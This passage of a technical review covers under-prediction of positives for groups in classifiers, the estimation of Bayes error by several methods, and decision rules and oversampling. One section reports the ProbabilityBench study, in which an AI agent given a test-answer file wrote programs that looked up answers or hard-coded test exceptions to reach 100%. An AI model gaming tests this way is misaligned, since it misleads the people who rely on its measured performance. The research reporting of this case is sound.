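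To test the theory, they trained decision trees on the Adult data and the Broward County records, and measured under-prediction in more than 70 subsets. A measure combining a subset's base rate with the prevalence of rare feature combinations had a correlation with the observed under-prediction of 0.56 on the Adult data and 0.85 on the Broward County records. The base rate alone reached 0.50 and 0.86, so rare combinations added a little on the Adult data and nothing on the Broward County records. The Bayes classifier would also be expected to produce a correlation with the base rate.

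*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) revises the view that data scarcity is a main cause. In one experiment, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data intact. In another, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive training labels to negative. The table gives the resulting gap in true positive rates between men and women for logistic regression on the Adult data.

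| Share removed or relabelled | Gap after removing women | Gap after relabelling high-earning women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.21 | 0.55 |

Removing four fifths of the women hardly changed the gap. Removal significantly widened it in only two of the eight combinations of data and group tested, probably because a group-blind model pools everyone. In the example with the perfect feature, pooling gives all 20 positives a score of (20 + 2)/(20 + 10) = 0.73, so the minority gets the same labels as the majority. A small sample does harm when the model has to learn something about the small group that it cannot learn from the large one. Wrong labels did far more harm than missing people, but they are negative legacy, and a model that reproduces them is fitting its data accurately.

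### Training by gradient descent

The training procedure can also distort the number of positive predictions. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each reducing the error slightly. Leino and colleagues tested its effect by training logistic regression on 100, 500 or 1,000 artificial cases. The data were designed so that half of all cases were positive and the Bayes classifier had no shortfall. Each class had one strongly informative feature, and many weak features all pointed towards the same class.

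The trained models gave the weak features more weight than the Bayes classifier does. Because these features all favoured the same class, the excess weight added up and the models over-predicted that class. The over-prediction grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training data increased. Other ways of fitting similar models to the same data produced a weaker effect or hardly any, so the cause is the fitting procedure rather than class overlap, which the paper's Proposition 1 covers.

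If this part of the over-prediction is avoidable, removing it should not reduce accuracy, and in most of the tests by Leino and colleagues it did not. A neural network that judged whether faces in celebrity photographs were attractive over-predicted the slightly more common label by 7.7 percentage points. Removing the weak features from its last layer cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. An L1 penalty was less reliable. On one medical data set, where 64.5% of cases belonged to the common class, it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 64.5% but also raised the over-prediction from 23.1 to 35.5 points. A classifier that gives everyone the common label would have the same accuracy and over-prediction.

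Bachoc and colleagues confirm that gradient descent can favour the majority, but by a different mechanism. They split the training error into majority and minority parts. When the minority is small, the best weights for the majority alone are close to the best weights for everyone. Almost everywhere else, a step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, so training first moves towards the best weights for the majority. The remaining distance is short, but the steps there are tiny. In their simplest example, with a step size of 0.01, closing 99% of that distance takes about 460 further steps.

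On the Adult data, high-earning women make up 3% of the training set. A neural network took about five times as long to reach 90% training accuracy on them as to reach 90% overall, so stopping training early leaves it predicting too few high earners among women. But the XGBoost results suggest that during part of the extra training the network only memorises individual women.

Longer training can also widen the differences between groups. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compared the gap in error between two groups under one shared linear model with the gap under separate models. With a strong penalty or short training, the two gaps were about equal. Weakening the penalty made the shared model's gap larger relative to the separate models' gap when the model had more parameters than training cases, and generally smaller when it had fewer.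 They conclude that an intermediate penalty or training time may be best. Their theory concerns errors, not counts of positives, so it bears on under-prediction only indirectly.

### Telling the added part from the irreducible part

A group's shortfall splits exactly into two amounts:

actual positives − predicted positives = (actual positives − sum of scores) + (sum of scores − predicted positives).

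The first is an error in the scores, and the second arises at the threshold. Blanzeisky (2024) makes the same distinction in *Underestimation Bias in Machine Learning*, where calibration within groups concerns the scores and underestimation concerns the labels.

A model can still be flawed when the first amount is zero. In the example with the halved weight, the scores add up to the right total, but among people with a score of 0.5, 65% are positive in the group with a base rate of 30% and 82% in the other group. Comparing scores with outcomes at each score level, separately for each group, reveals this kind of shrinkage. It does not reveal that a model ignores useful information, as when it gives every applicant to the training course the same score of 0.24.

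To check whether a model is leaving information unused, a builder can make it more flexible and measure how its US score and its accuracy on new cases change. If both rise, as when Cunningham and Delany went from 5 trees to 50, the model was underfitting, and this had added to the shortfall in positive predictions. If the US score rises but accuracy falls, as with their larger recidivism tree, the extra positives probably come from noise. If accuracy stays level, the comparison is inconclusive, because relabelling people whose true probability is close to 1/2 changes the number of predicted positives a lot but barely affects the error rate.

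Retraining a model on resampled data shows how much its predictions depend on the particular training set. When Cooper and colleagues did this on the Adult data, their forests disagreed more about men than about women, so this instability is unlikely to explain a larger shortfall among women. Learning curves, which track error as the training set grows, test the effect of sample size more directly.

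All these checks compare one trained model with another. They can prove that part of a shortfall was avoidable, but whatever remains may still come from a weakness all the models share. Finding out how much of the shortfall is irreducible requires estimating η(x), or at least the Bayes error, for each group.

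## Estimating Bayes error, overall and by group

No classifier's true error rate can be lower than the Bayes error, so a good model's test error gives an upper limit on the Bayes error but no lower limit. A model that misclassifies 15% of new cases may have reached the lowest possible error rate, or a better model might make half as many errors.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* fits a learning curve, αn^(−β) + δ, to each group's error, where n is the number of training cases. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the error approaches δ. Because δ includes both the Bayes error and any error this type of model would make even with unlimited data, it is only an upper limit on the Bayes error. It is also hard to estimate, because the first term dominates at practical sample sizes.

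### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Suppose a data set has 1,000 people, 400 of whom have a positive outcome, and one feature, recorded so precisely that no two people share a value. The positive outcomes show no visible pattern. Two different populations could have produced these records. In one, the feature is irrelevant and η(x) is 0.4 for everyone, so the Bayes error is 40%. In the other, the feature completely determines the outcome, so the Bayes error is zero, but positive and negative outcomes alternate too finely and irregularly for the pattern to be visible in 1,000 records. Any method that uses only the records must return the same estimate for both populations.

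András Antos, Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved in 1999 that for any estimator of Bayes error, there is some population for which the estimate approaches the true value arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues cite this result when they warn that noise is hard to estimate. Estimators therefore rely on assumptions, most often that people with similar features have similar true probabilities of a positive outcome.

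### Bounds from the distance between classes

The oldest methods measure how far apart the two classes lie. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the shares of positives and of negatives who have features x, and let b be the base rate. The Bayes error is the sum over x of the smaller of b·f₁(x) and (1 − b)·f₀(x). The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so

Bayes error ≤ √(b(1 − b)) × ρ, where ρ is the sum over x of √(f₁(x)·f₀(x)).

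The number ρ, which the statistician Anil Bhattacharyya introduced in 1943, is 1 when the classes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. It also gives a lower bound, ½(1 − √(1 − 4b(1 − b)ρ²)). For two bell curves at distance d, ρ is exp(−d²/8). In the earlier example with d = 1 and a base rate of 30%, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.40, and the true Bayes error is 0.25. The upper bound is uninformative in this case, because predicting that everyone is negative has an error rate of only 0.30.

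Another upper bound on the Bayes error needs only the average features of each class and how much the features vary within classes. The bound is 2b(1 − b) ÷ (1 + b(1 − b)D²), where D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages. In the same example, it is 0.35.

### Bounds from nearest neighbours

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found bounds on Bayes error that do not require knowing the distributions of the two classes. They studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. With enough data, that training case has almost the same true probability η as the new one. Two people with the same η have different outcomes with probability 2η(1 − η), so the classifier's error rate R approaches the average of 2η(1 − η).

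At each x, this quantity is at least the smaller of η and 1 − η, so R is at least the Bayes error E. Its average is also at most 2E(1 − E), because the curve 2m(1 − m) bends downwards. Solving for E gives

½(1 − √(1 − 2R)) ≤ E ≤ R.

In the training-course example, the lower bound is 15.5% and the upper bound, R, is 26.2%, so the true Bayes error of 18% lies between them. Letting several neighbours vote usually narrows the interval. Both bounds assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the nearest neighbour may be far away and have a different η, which can raise R and therefore the lower bound.

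### Density estimation

A third approach is to estimate η(x) itself. The analyst places a small bell curve on every training case and, at each x, adds up the curves of the positive cases and, separately, the curves of all cases. The first sum divided by the second estimates η(x), and the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) estimates the Bayes error. The result depends on the width of the curves. If they are very narrow, the label of each training case appears certain and the estimated Bayes error falls towards zero. If they are very wide, every estimate of η(x) is close to the base rate, so the estimated Bayes error is close to the share of the rarer class.

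In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) compared density estimation, nearest neighbours and a divergence measure based on the shortest tree linking all cases. They ran 2,500 simulations in each scenario, using artificial classes with known Bayes error. Some classes were simple clusters, and others were spread over the surface of a sphere. Nearest neighbours were by far the most accurate overall. To keep 95% of the estimates within a range of less than five percentage points, the method needed at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 per class with only four features. Other methods became more accurate than nearest neighbours as the number of features grew, but they did not reach this target.

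The Adult data are small by this standard. The training file contains about 1,200 women with high salaries, and Chen and colleagues had 105 features after they turned each category into a yes-or-no column.

### Conflicting answers on the Adult data

Chen and colleagues used three of these methods to estimate the Bayes error separately for men and women. The table also includes the error of predicting a low salary for everyone, in the first row, and the error of their random forest, in the last row, calculated from the forest's false negative and false positive rates.

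| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Low salary for everyone | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis, upper bound | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Bhattacharyya, lower and upper bounds | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Nearest neighbours, lower and upper bounds | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The Mahalanobis bounds are almost uninformative about the Bayes error, since predicting a low salary for everyone gives an error rate about as low. Still, if Chen and colleagues used the standard formula, the bounds imply a distance between the classes of about 1.5 for men and 2.3 for women. The forest's mistakes implied 1.5 and 2.0, so both calculations suggest that the features separate high earners from low earners better among women.

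The other two methods contradict each other. For men, the Bhattacharyya upper bound of 0.040 is below the nearest-neighbour lower bound of 0.10, so at least one of them is wrong. If the Bhattacharyya bounds were right, some classifier could achieve an error rate below 4% on the Adult data as a whole, but the XGBoost model that Bachoc and colleagues trained in 2025 had an error rate of about 13%.

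The Bhattacharyya figures are probably too low because ρ is hard to estimate with 105 features. Most combinations of features occur only once, so a direct count finds almost no overlap between the classes. The usual alternative is to assume normal distributions, which fit yes-or-no features badly. The nearest-neighbour lower bound may be too high if the neighbours are too far apart. All three methods give a higher figure for men than for women, and that ordering is better supported than any single figure.

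### Averaging soft labels

If each case has a soft label c that equals its true probability, the Bayes error can be estimated without any features. Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed this in 2023. The estimate is the average of min(c, 1 − c). For five cases with soft labels of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80, it is

(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 5 = 0.21.

The same labels also give the Bayes classifier's US score, which is the number of labels that are 1/2 or higher, divided by the sum of all labels. Here it is 1 ÷ 1.65, or 0.61.

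Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, an estimate from n cases is within √(3.69 / (8n)) of the true Bayes error. That is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.7 for 10,000. The bound does not depend on the number of features, and the features can stay private.

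Soft labels are hard to obtain. One way is to ask many people to label the same case and use the share who answer yes, but this makes the estimated Bayes error too low on average. If the true probability is 0.5 and two people label the case, they agree half the time. The soft label is then 0 or 1 and the case adds nothing to the estimate, so it adds 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. Ushio and colleagues prove that with m labels for a case whose true probability is η, the average underestimate is at most η(1 − η) ÷ (m|2η − 1|). With 50 labels, the bound is 0.024 for a true probability of 0.4 and 0.001 for one of 0.05.

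Repeated labelling does not work for most outcomes in fairness research. A student takes the final exam once, and a census records one salary per person, so the soft label is always 0 or 1 and the estimated Bayes error is zero. Asking 50 people to guess someone's salary would measure how much they disagree, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

Analysts can also estimate Bayes error from a trained model's scores, as Sharma and colleagues did on the Adult data, by averaging min(s, 1 − s) over all cases, where s is a case's score. If the scores are calibrated, this average equals the model's own error rate at a cutoff of 1/2, because a share s of the cases with score s are positive and the cutoff misclassifies a share min(s, 1 − s) of them. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme case in which two equally large classes do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero, but a calibrated score of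 0.5 for everyone gives an estimate of 0.5.

### Distorted soft labels and how to repair them

Soft labels can also be systematically wrong. The original labels of CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, were based on full-size pictures found by searching the web. Other researchers later collected soft labels by asking about 50 people to label each of the 10,000 shrunken test images, which are harder to recognise, so people disagreed more. For telling animals from other objects, these soft labels gave a Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. The true Bayes error is a lower limit, so it cannot be higher than the error of an actual model unless that model was lucky or had learned the test answers.

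Labels that lie too close to 1/2 make the estimated Bayes error too high, and labels that lie too close to 0 or 1 make it too low. To correct them, Ushio and colleagues use isotonic regression, which needs one real outcome for each case in addition to its soft label. It has three steps:

1. Sort the cases by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of numbers that never decreases and comes closest to the real outcomes, measured by squared error. In practice, wherever an outcome of 1 comes before an outcome of 0, the method pools the cases involved and gives them their average.
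3. Average min(c, 1 − c) over the new labels.

The table applies this to the five cases above, after a distortion that pulled their labels towards 1/2.

| True probability | Distorted label | Outcome | Repaired label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| **Estimated Bayes error** | | | |
| 0.21 | 0.42 | | 0.20 |

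The distorted labels double the Bayes error estimate, and the repair brings it back close to the right value, though with five cases such a close match is luck. The repair does not restore the US score. The repaired labels sum to 2 and three of them are at least 1/2, so the score is 1.5 instead of 0.61. Small errors near 1/2 barely change the Bayes error, but they move cases across the threshold, which changes the number of predicted positives.

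The repair works if the distortion preserves the order of the cases, so that a higher true probability always gives a higher soft label. Then the error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3) for n cases, apart from a smaller term. At that rate, making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times as many cases. In simulations without other noise, the estimates stayed almost exact as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

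Ushio and colleagues applied the method to 32,829 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' average score as the soft label and the final decision as the outcome. A higher score generally means a better chance of acceptance, though the score is not a probability. If some papers had better chances than others with higher scores, the method would estimate the error of the best rule that uses only the average score, which is an upper limit on the Bayes error.

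The order of the soft labels is especially likely to be wrong between groups. If annotators understate the chances of one group more than those of another, two people with the same true probability get different soft labels. A single fit for all groups can't correct this, so each group needs its own, as each language did in the 2026 study of values in text.

### Checking an estimator when the truth is unknown

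The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, but adding noise to the outcomes changes it in a known way. FeeBee uses this to evaluate estimators of Bayes error. With probability ρ (unrelated to Bhattacharyya's ρ), it replaces each outcome with a fair coin toss, which turns a Bayes error of E into ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)E. Since E lies between zero and the error of the best known model, the new Bayes error must fall within a known range. FeeBee repeats this for many noise levels and records how far the estimates fall outside the range on average.

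Ushio and colleagues used it to compare ways of repairing soft labels. On two image and three language data sets, isotonic regression missed the range by only 0.001 to 0.003 on average. Beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers, missed it by 0.088 on one of the image sets. How well sorting the labels into bins worked depended on the number of bins.

### Limits for balanced error

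Because the Bayes error says little about a rare outcome, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the lowest possible balanced error rate, the average of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It is half the average of

min(η(x)/b, (1 − η(x))/(1 − b)),

and a threshold at the base rate achieves it. For the five cases, where b is 0.33, the lowest balanced error is 0.26. The Bayes classifier has a balanced error of 0.29, with a false negative rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 6%. The paper derives a similar formula for the highest possible AUC.

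These formulas need the base rate, and the natural estimate is the average of the soft labels. Ushio and colleagues point out that an earlier method, from 2024, instead used the share of soft labels that are at least 1/2, which can be wrong no matter how much data there is. Counting positives from a classifier's labels is the same mistake. In the five cases, the 2024 method would give a base rate of 20% instead of 33%.

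In a simulation with 10,000 cases and a base rate of 20%, distorted soft labels gave errors about ten times the width of the confidence interval, while labels corrected by isotonic regression gave estimates close to the truth. The guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes, because the bound on the error is proportional to 1/b when the base rate b is below one half. The bound is almost three times as large at a base rate of 11% as at 30%.

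### Tests where the exact answer is known

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built text data whose Bayes error they can calculate exactly. They wrote three simulated worlds, in which a model predicts whether a paper is accepted, whether an AI worker has hidden a secret in a file name, or whether a company defaults on its debt. In the credit world, a fixed rule decides each default from eight factors, the company's sector, the business cycle and a random adjustment. A short memo describes the company but leaves out the adjustment and sometimes other factors. To find η for a memo, they add up the probabilities of all the hidden situations that would produce it, then calculate what share of that total ends in default.

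About 21% of the companies default (b). The Bayes error is 2.6% when the memo gives all eight factors, 10.8% when it omits the company's cash buffer, and 16.7% when it also omits how much debt falls due soon. The lowest possible US score, 1 − Bayes error ÷ b, drops from 0.88 with all eight factors to 0.21 with both omissions.

Dai and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour bounds on samples of up to 4,000 cases from the credit and peer-review worlds. Even the lower bound was often above the true Bayes error, especially when the memos gave all the factors. Larger samples reduced this error only slowly. Part of it came from eight irrelevant fields in each memo, such as the number of pages, which made similar cases look different. Removing these fields lowered the estimates, but they were still too high.

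This weakens the case for the nearest-neighbour figures on the Adult data. The data has 105 columns, many of little use, so the lower bound of 0.10 for men may well be too high. Men's Bayes error could then lie between the two methods' figures of 0.04 and 0.10.

### Why a model can appear to beat the limit

The Bayes error is an average over the whole population, and a test set contains only one outcome per case. In the easiest credit setting, the Bayes classifier classifies about 97.4% of all cases correctly. Its measured accuracy on test sets of 500 cases varies by about 0.7 percentage points from set to set, depending on which outcomes occur. It therefore scores above 97.4% on roughly half of these sets, and a slightly worse model can also do so by luck.

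A large excess over the Bayes classifier's accuracy needs another explanation. Dai and colleagues asked an AI agent to write prediction programs and, in some trials, gave it a file with the test answers. One program for the credit task looked up the answers and scored 100%. Its expected accuracy, which is the average of the exact probabilities that its labels are right, was 96.1%, below the Bayes classifier's 97.5% on the same cases. Without the answer file, the program's measured accuracy fell to 83.8%.

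Another program, for the hidden-secret task, applied the correct rule but also listed eleven exceptions from the test set. It also scored 100%, but its expected accuracy was 96.2%, against a limit of 98.2%. The exceptions made its predictions worse because the rule had given the more probable label in all eleven cases. Expected accuracy cannot exceed the limit, but calculating it requires the exact probabilities, which real data do not provide. The same problem affects FeeBee, which relies on the error of the best known model and gives the wrong range if that model learned the test answers.

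Models may not come close to the Bayes error even when it is low. In the credit and peer-review worlds, the largest gaps among the logistic regression models and the programs written without access to the answers occurred where the Bayes error was lowest.

### Recent estimates for real benchmarks

GoEmotions is a set of Reddit comments, each labeled by several people with the emotions they saw in it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats every emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and estimates an average Bayes error of 3.7%. The estimates range from 0.3% for grief to 21.8% for "neutral". The paper treats this range as showing which emotions are hard to predict. This is only partly right, because so few comments express grief that a classifier could have an error of 0.3% and still miss most of them.

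The paper then compares the estimated limit with the error of a trained classifier. The estimated share of that error that is irreducible is 38% with the paper's most cautious method, 52% with a simpler one, and between 90% and 103% with two others. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier's error was lower than the limit, and the paper treats it as a warning about the estimator. The only conclusion that held up across the paper's checks was that at least a third of the error is irreducible. The classifier could therefore be close to the limit already, or a better one might remove up to two thirds of its mistakes.

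The Adult data give a similar range. Weighting the nearest-neighbour bounds by the numbers of men and women gives an overall Bayes error between 8% and 15%. The 2025 XGBoost model has an error of 13%, so on these figures a better model could reduce the error by at most five percentage points, unless the lower bound is too high.

### Estimates for small groups

An analyst can apply any of these methods to one group at a time, but the results are less certain for smaller groups. Even with exact soft labels for all 832 Hispanic patients in Chen and colleagues' intensive-care data, the estimated Bayes error is guaranteed only to within 2.4 percentage points. That is a wide margin, because the Bayes error cannot exceed the group's death rate of 10.3%. The corresponding lower limit on the US score is uncertain by 0.23 either way.

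Without exact soft labels, the estimates can also be biased, and more so for a small group. Its members are farther apart, so nearest-neighbour bounds tend to be too high. Someone comparing the groups' Bayes errors may then conclude that a minority's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, when the difference comes from the number of cases. Randomly sampling the larger group down to the size of the smaller one makes the comparison fairer. Training a separate model for each group doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult data, the error rose for both sexes because each model had fewer cases to learn from.

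The measured under-prediction is uncertain for the same reason. The precision of a false negative rate depends on the number of actual positives in the test set. The test set for the Adult data contained about 1,300 high-earning men and 240 high-earning women, which is why Chen and colleagues' margin of error was more than twice as wide for women as for men. The intensive-care study held out a quarter of its patients for testing, which would include about 21 deaths among Hispanic patients. If a model missed half of those deaths, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

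A gap between groups can also shrink as the training set grows. On the Adult data, the difference in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% when Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases. They conclude that giving up accuracy to close such a gap may be a mistake when the sample is small.

Checking many small groups at once makes errors appear where there are none. Dai and colleagues divided their simulated cases into about 50 overlapping groups, sorted each group's scores into ten bins, and took the largest difference between scores and outcomes, weighted by bin size. When they used the exact true probabilities as scores, the real difference was zero in every group, but the measured one was above zero at every sample size they tried because it was the largest of several hundred chance differences.

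## Changing the decision rule

Even when a model's scores equal the true probabilities, the rule that turns scores into labels can predict too few positives for a group. A developer can change this rule without new data or retraining. The new rule can make the number of predicted positives match the number of actual positives, but it will then make more mistakes than the Bayes classifier.

In the bell-curve example for women, the curves are 1.5 apart and the base rate is 11%, so 110 of every 1,000 women are high earners. The Bayes classifier labels 43 of the 1,000 positive, and 29 of those are high earners. Lowering the decision threshold from 0.50 to about 0.285 raises the number labeled positive to 110, which matches the number of high earners, but only 54 of the labels are correct. The share of high earners found rises from 26% to 49%, and the error rate rises from 9.6% to 11.2%.

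The lower threshold is also the best choice for someone who considers a missed positive about 2.5 times as bad as a false positive. Labelling a person with true probability η negative then has an expected loss of 2.5η, and labelling her positive has an expected loss of 1 − η. The positive label has the smaller expected loss when η is above 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

### Choosing whom to label

A builder who wants a fixed number of positive predictions should give them to the people with the highest scores. If a rule labels one person positive and a higher-scoring person negative, swapping their labels keeps the count the same and lowers the expected number of mistakes.

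In the training-course example, the scores add up to 240 passes. The rule predicts a pass for all 100 applicants in band D and for 140 of the 200 in band C, chosen at random because they all have the same score. It makes 208 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, compared with 180 for the Bayes classifier. A common alternative is to label every applicant at random, with the probability of predicting a pass equal to the applicant's score. This also predicts 240 passes on average, but it makes 262 mistakes, because it predicts a pass for some applicants in band A and a fail for some in band D.

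### Labels in a voter file

Dong and colleagues compared such rules on a commercial file covering 261.5 million American voters. The vendor gives each voter a probability for each of five racial and ethnic groups, and a label that is almost always the most likely group. North Carolina voters can state their race when they register, so the researchers could check the labels of 6.4 million people.

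Counting by label gave 28.2% fewer Black voters than the self-reports did (a US score of 0.72), a shortfall of over 400,000 people. It also gave 20.1% fewer Asian, 14.9% fewer Hispanic and 32.8% fewer Native American voters, and 10.1% more white voters. Adding up the probabilities instead still gave a total 16.3% too low for Black voters, so miscalibrated probabilities account for 16.3 points of the shortfall and picking the most likely group accounts for the other 11.9. Picking the most likely group gave fewer voters of colour than the probabilities implied everywhere except New Mexico, Hawaii and Washington, DC. In Hawaii and Washington, DC, the largest group is not white, and the rule inflated that group's count instead.

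The researchers then relabelled the voters with a matching rule. The rule adds up the voters' probabilities for each group to get that group's target number of labels. It then assigns the labels so that every group meets its target and the total probability of the labels is as high as possible. The last column of the table adds up the differences between each group's share of the labels and its share of the self-reports.

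| Rule | Accuracy | Distance from self-reported shares |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 0.844 | 0.150 |
| Matched state totals | 0.841 | 0.074 |
| Matched county totals | 0.834 | 0.074 |
| Random sampling from the probabilities | 0.776 | 0.074 |
| Likeliest group, only if its probability is at least 0.8 | 0.928 | 0.352 |

Matching halved the distance and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Random sampling achieved the same distance but lowered accuracy by almost seven points. The distance of 0.074 that remains in all three cases comes from the scores, and no rule based only on their totals can remove it. The last rule looks accurate because it leaves 32% of voters unlabeled, and the labels it does assign are the least representative.

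Matching only the state total tends to fill a group's quota with people from counties where the group is already numerous, because those people have higher probabilities. Matching each county separately avoids this but loses another 0.7 points.

The loss of accuracy is larger with some other models. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 4.2 million North Carolina voters with two publicly available sets of probabilities, and matching lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 3.8 points. With the second set, matching also moved the totals further from the self-reports, because the probabilities for white voters were too low and matching reproduced that error. Picking the most likely group is guaranteed to be the most accurate rule only when the probabilities are right. They were wrong in the commercial file, where one compromise between accuracy and matching was slightly more accurate than that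 rule, at 0.846.

### What Theorem 2 proves

Dong and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares independent and joint decision rules, assuming exact probabilities. An independent rule labels each person using only that person's scores, as thresholds, picking the most likely class and random sampling all do. A joint rule, such as matching, uses everyone's scores before labeling anyone. Performance is a weighted sum of a rule's accuracy and the closeness of its label shares to a target. Picking the most likely class is the only independent rule that can be optimal, and only when closeness to the target has no weight. For every other weighting, some joint rule does better than all independent ones.

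In the two-class proof, if an independent rule sometimes labels a person positive and someone with a higher score negative, swapping their labels improves accuracy without changing the totals, so only fixed thresholds remain as candidates. For a threshold below 1/2, let δ be the chance that a person's score falls between it and 1/2. With probability δᴺ, all N people in a sample have such scores. The rule then labels everyone positive, although each person is more likely to be negative and the target requires at least one negative label. Changing one label to negative improves accuracy and brings the totals closer to the target, so the fixed threshold is not optimal.

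The argument is valid, but the sample it relies on almost never occurs. In the example, 6.7% of women have scores between 0.285 and 0.5, so the chance that all 100 women in a sample do is about 1 in 10¹¹⁷. The theorem shows that a fixed threshold loses something but doesn't show how much. The voter file suggests that the loss is small. Dong and colleagues trained a simple model on the matched labels of about 10,000 voters to learn fixed boundaries between the groups, then applied it to the rest. Its accuracy was 0.841, the same as full matching, and its totals were nearly the same. A joint rule matters more when a batch is small or when many people share a score, as in band C.

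### When to add up probabilities

Estimating a total, such as the number of Black voters in a state, does not require labels. Dong and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities instead, and using labels only for tasks that need a decision about each person, such as choosing who gets a leaflet.

The sum is reliable only if the scores are calibrated in the population it covers. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a database meet a given criterion. Over 1.66 million pairs of records and criteria, its calibrated probabilities added up to 1.01 times the true count. The ratio was 2.26 for criteria that fewer than 1% of the records met and 0.90 for criteria that more than 20% met. Because an accurate overall total can include large errors for rare categories, anyone who adds up scores for a small group should first compare the total with a labelled sample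 from that group.

### Oversampling as a hidden threshold change

Many builders fix under-prediction by changing the training data instead of the threshold. In oversampling, they include the rare positives more than once. Suppose that a group's positives appear k times each, and that the model knows the group and fits the new data perfectly. Among people with features x there are now kη positives for every 1 − η negatives, so the model's score is

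kη ÷ (kη + 1 − η).

This exceeds 1/2 when η exceeds 1/(1 + k). Doubling a group's positives therefore lowers its threshold on η from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the program still uses a cutoff of 1/2 for the scores. The table shows the effect for women in the example.

| Copies of each positive | Equivalent threshold | Labelled positive | US | Positives found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.3% | 0.39 | 26% | 9.6% |
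| 2 | 0.33 | 8.8% | 0.80 | 43% | 10.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.285 | 11.0% | 1.00 | 49% | 11.2% |
| 8.1 | 0.11 | 28.7% | 2.61 | 77% | 22.7% |

The last row shows the usual approach, which is to make the classes equally large. The equivalent threshold is then the base rate, as *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) also derives. Full balancing turns a large under-prediction into a much larger over-prediction.

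Oversampling positives also makes the scores too high. If each pass in the training-course example counts twice, the score in band C rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and the scores of all 1,000 applicants add up to 341, although only 240 pass. A builder who knows k can invert the formula to recover η.

Recent evidence is consistent with this arithmetic. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews SMOTE, a method that creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. It reports that rebalancing the training data for logistic regression made the predicted probabilities of the rare class far too high and did not raise the AUC. It also reports that rebalancing improved the balance between false positives and false negatives only as much as moving the threshold did. In a test of 1,566 models on four health databases, rebalancing likewise made predicted risks too high and generally did not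 raise the AUC. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected measured calibration.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five data sets and found that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased. The formula for recovering the original probabilities worked after undersampling, which discards negatives, but not after SMOTE, which adds interpolated positives. The interpolated cases change the positives' features as well as their number, so SMOTE does more than shift the threshold.

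### Synthetic counterfactuals

Blanzeisky and Cunningham's remedy for underestimation, a variant of the same idea, adds artificial positive cases to the disadvantaged group in one of two ways. The first copies negative members of the group and changes the copies' outcome to positive. The second copies positive members of the favoured group and changes the copies' group. The paper calls these Counterfactual-F and Counterfactual-L, but its text and its algorithm assign the names in opposite ways, so "label flip" and "group flip" are clearer.

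The label flip adds no information about who is likely to be positive. If a builder copies a fraction r of the group's negatives and relabels the copies, there are η + r(1 − η) positives for every 1 − η negatives at x. A perfectly fitted model then labels people positive when η is at least

(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r).

Blanzeisky and Cunningham first added as many artificial cases as the group had positives. At a base rate of 11%, this means copying 12% of the negatives and relabeling the copies as positive, which lowers the threshold only to 0.47 and raises the US score from 0.39 to 0.45. At a base rate of 30%, it means copying and relabeling 43% of the negatives, which lowers the threshold to 0.36. Lowering the threshold to 0.285 at a base rate of 11% would require copying and relabeling 60% of the negatives.

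The group flip has the same effect as doubling the disadvantaged group's positives if positives look alike in both groups. Otherwise, the model learns from the copies that members of the disadvantaged group who resemble the favoured group's positives are likely to be positive, which may be false.

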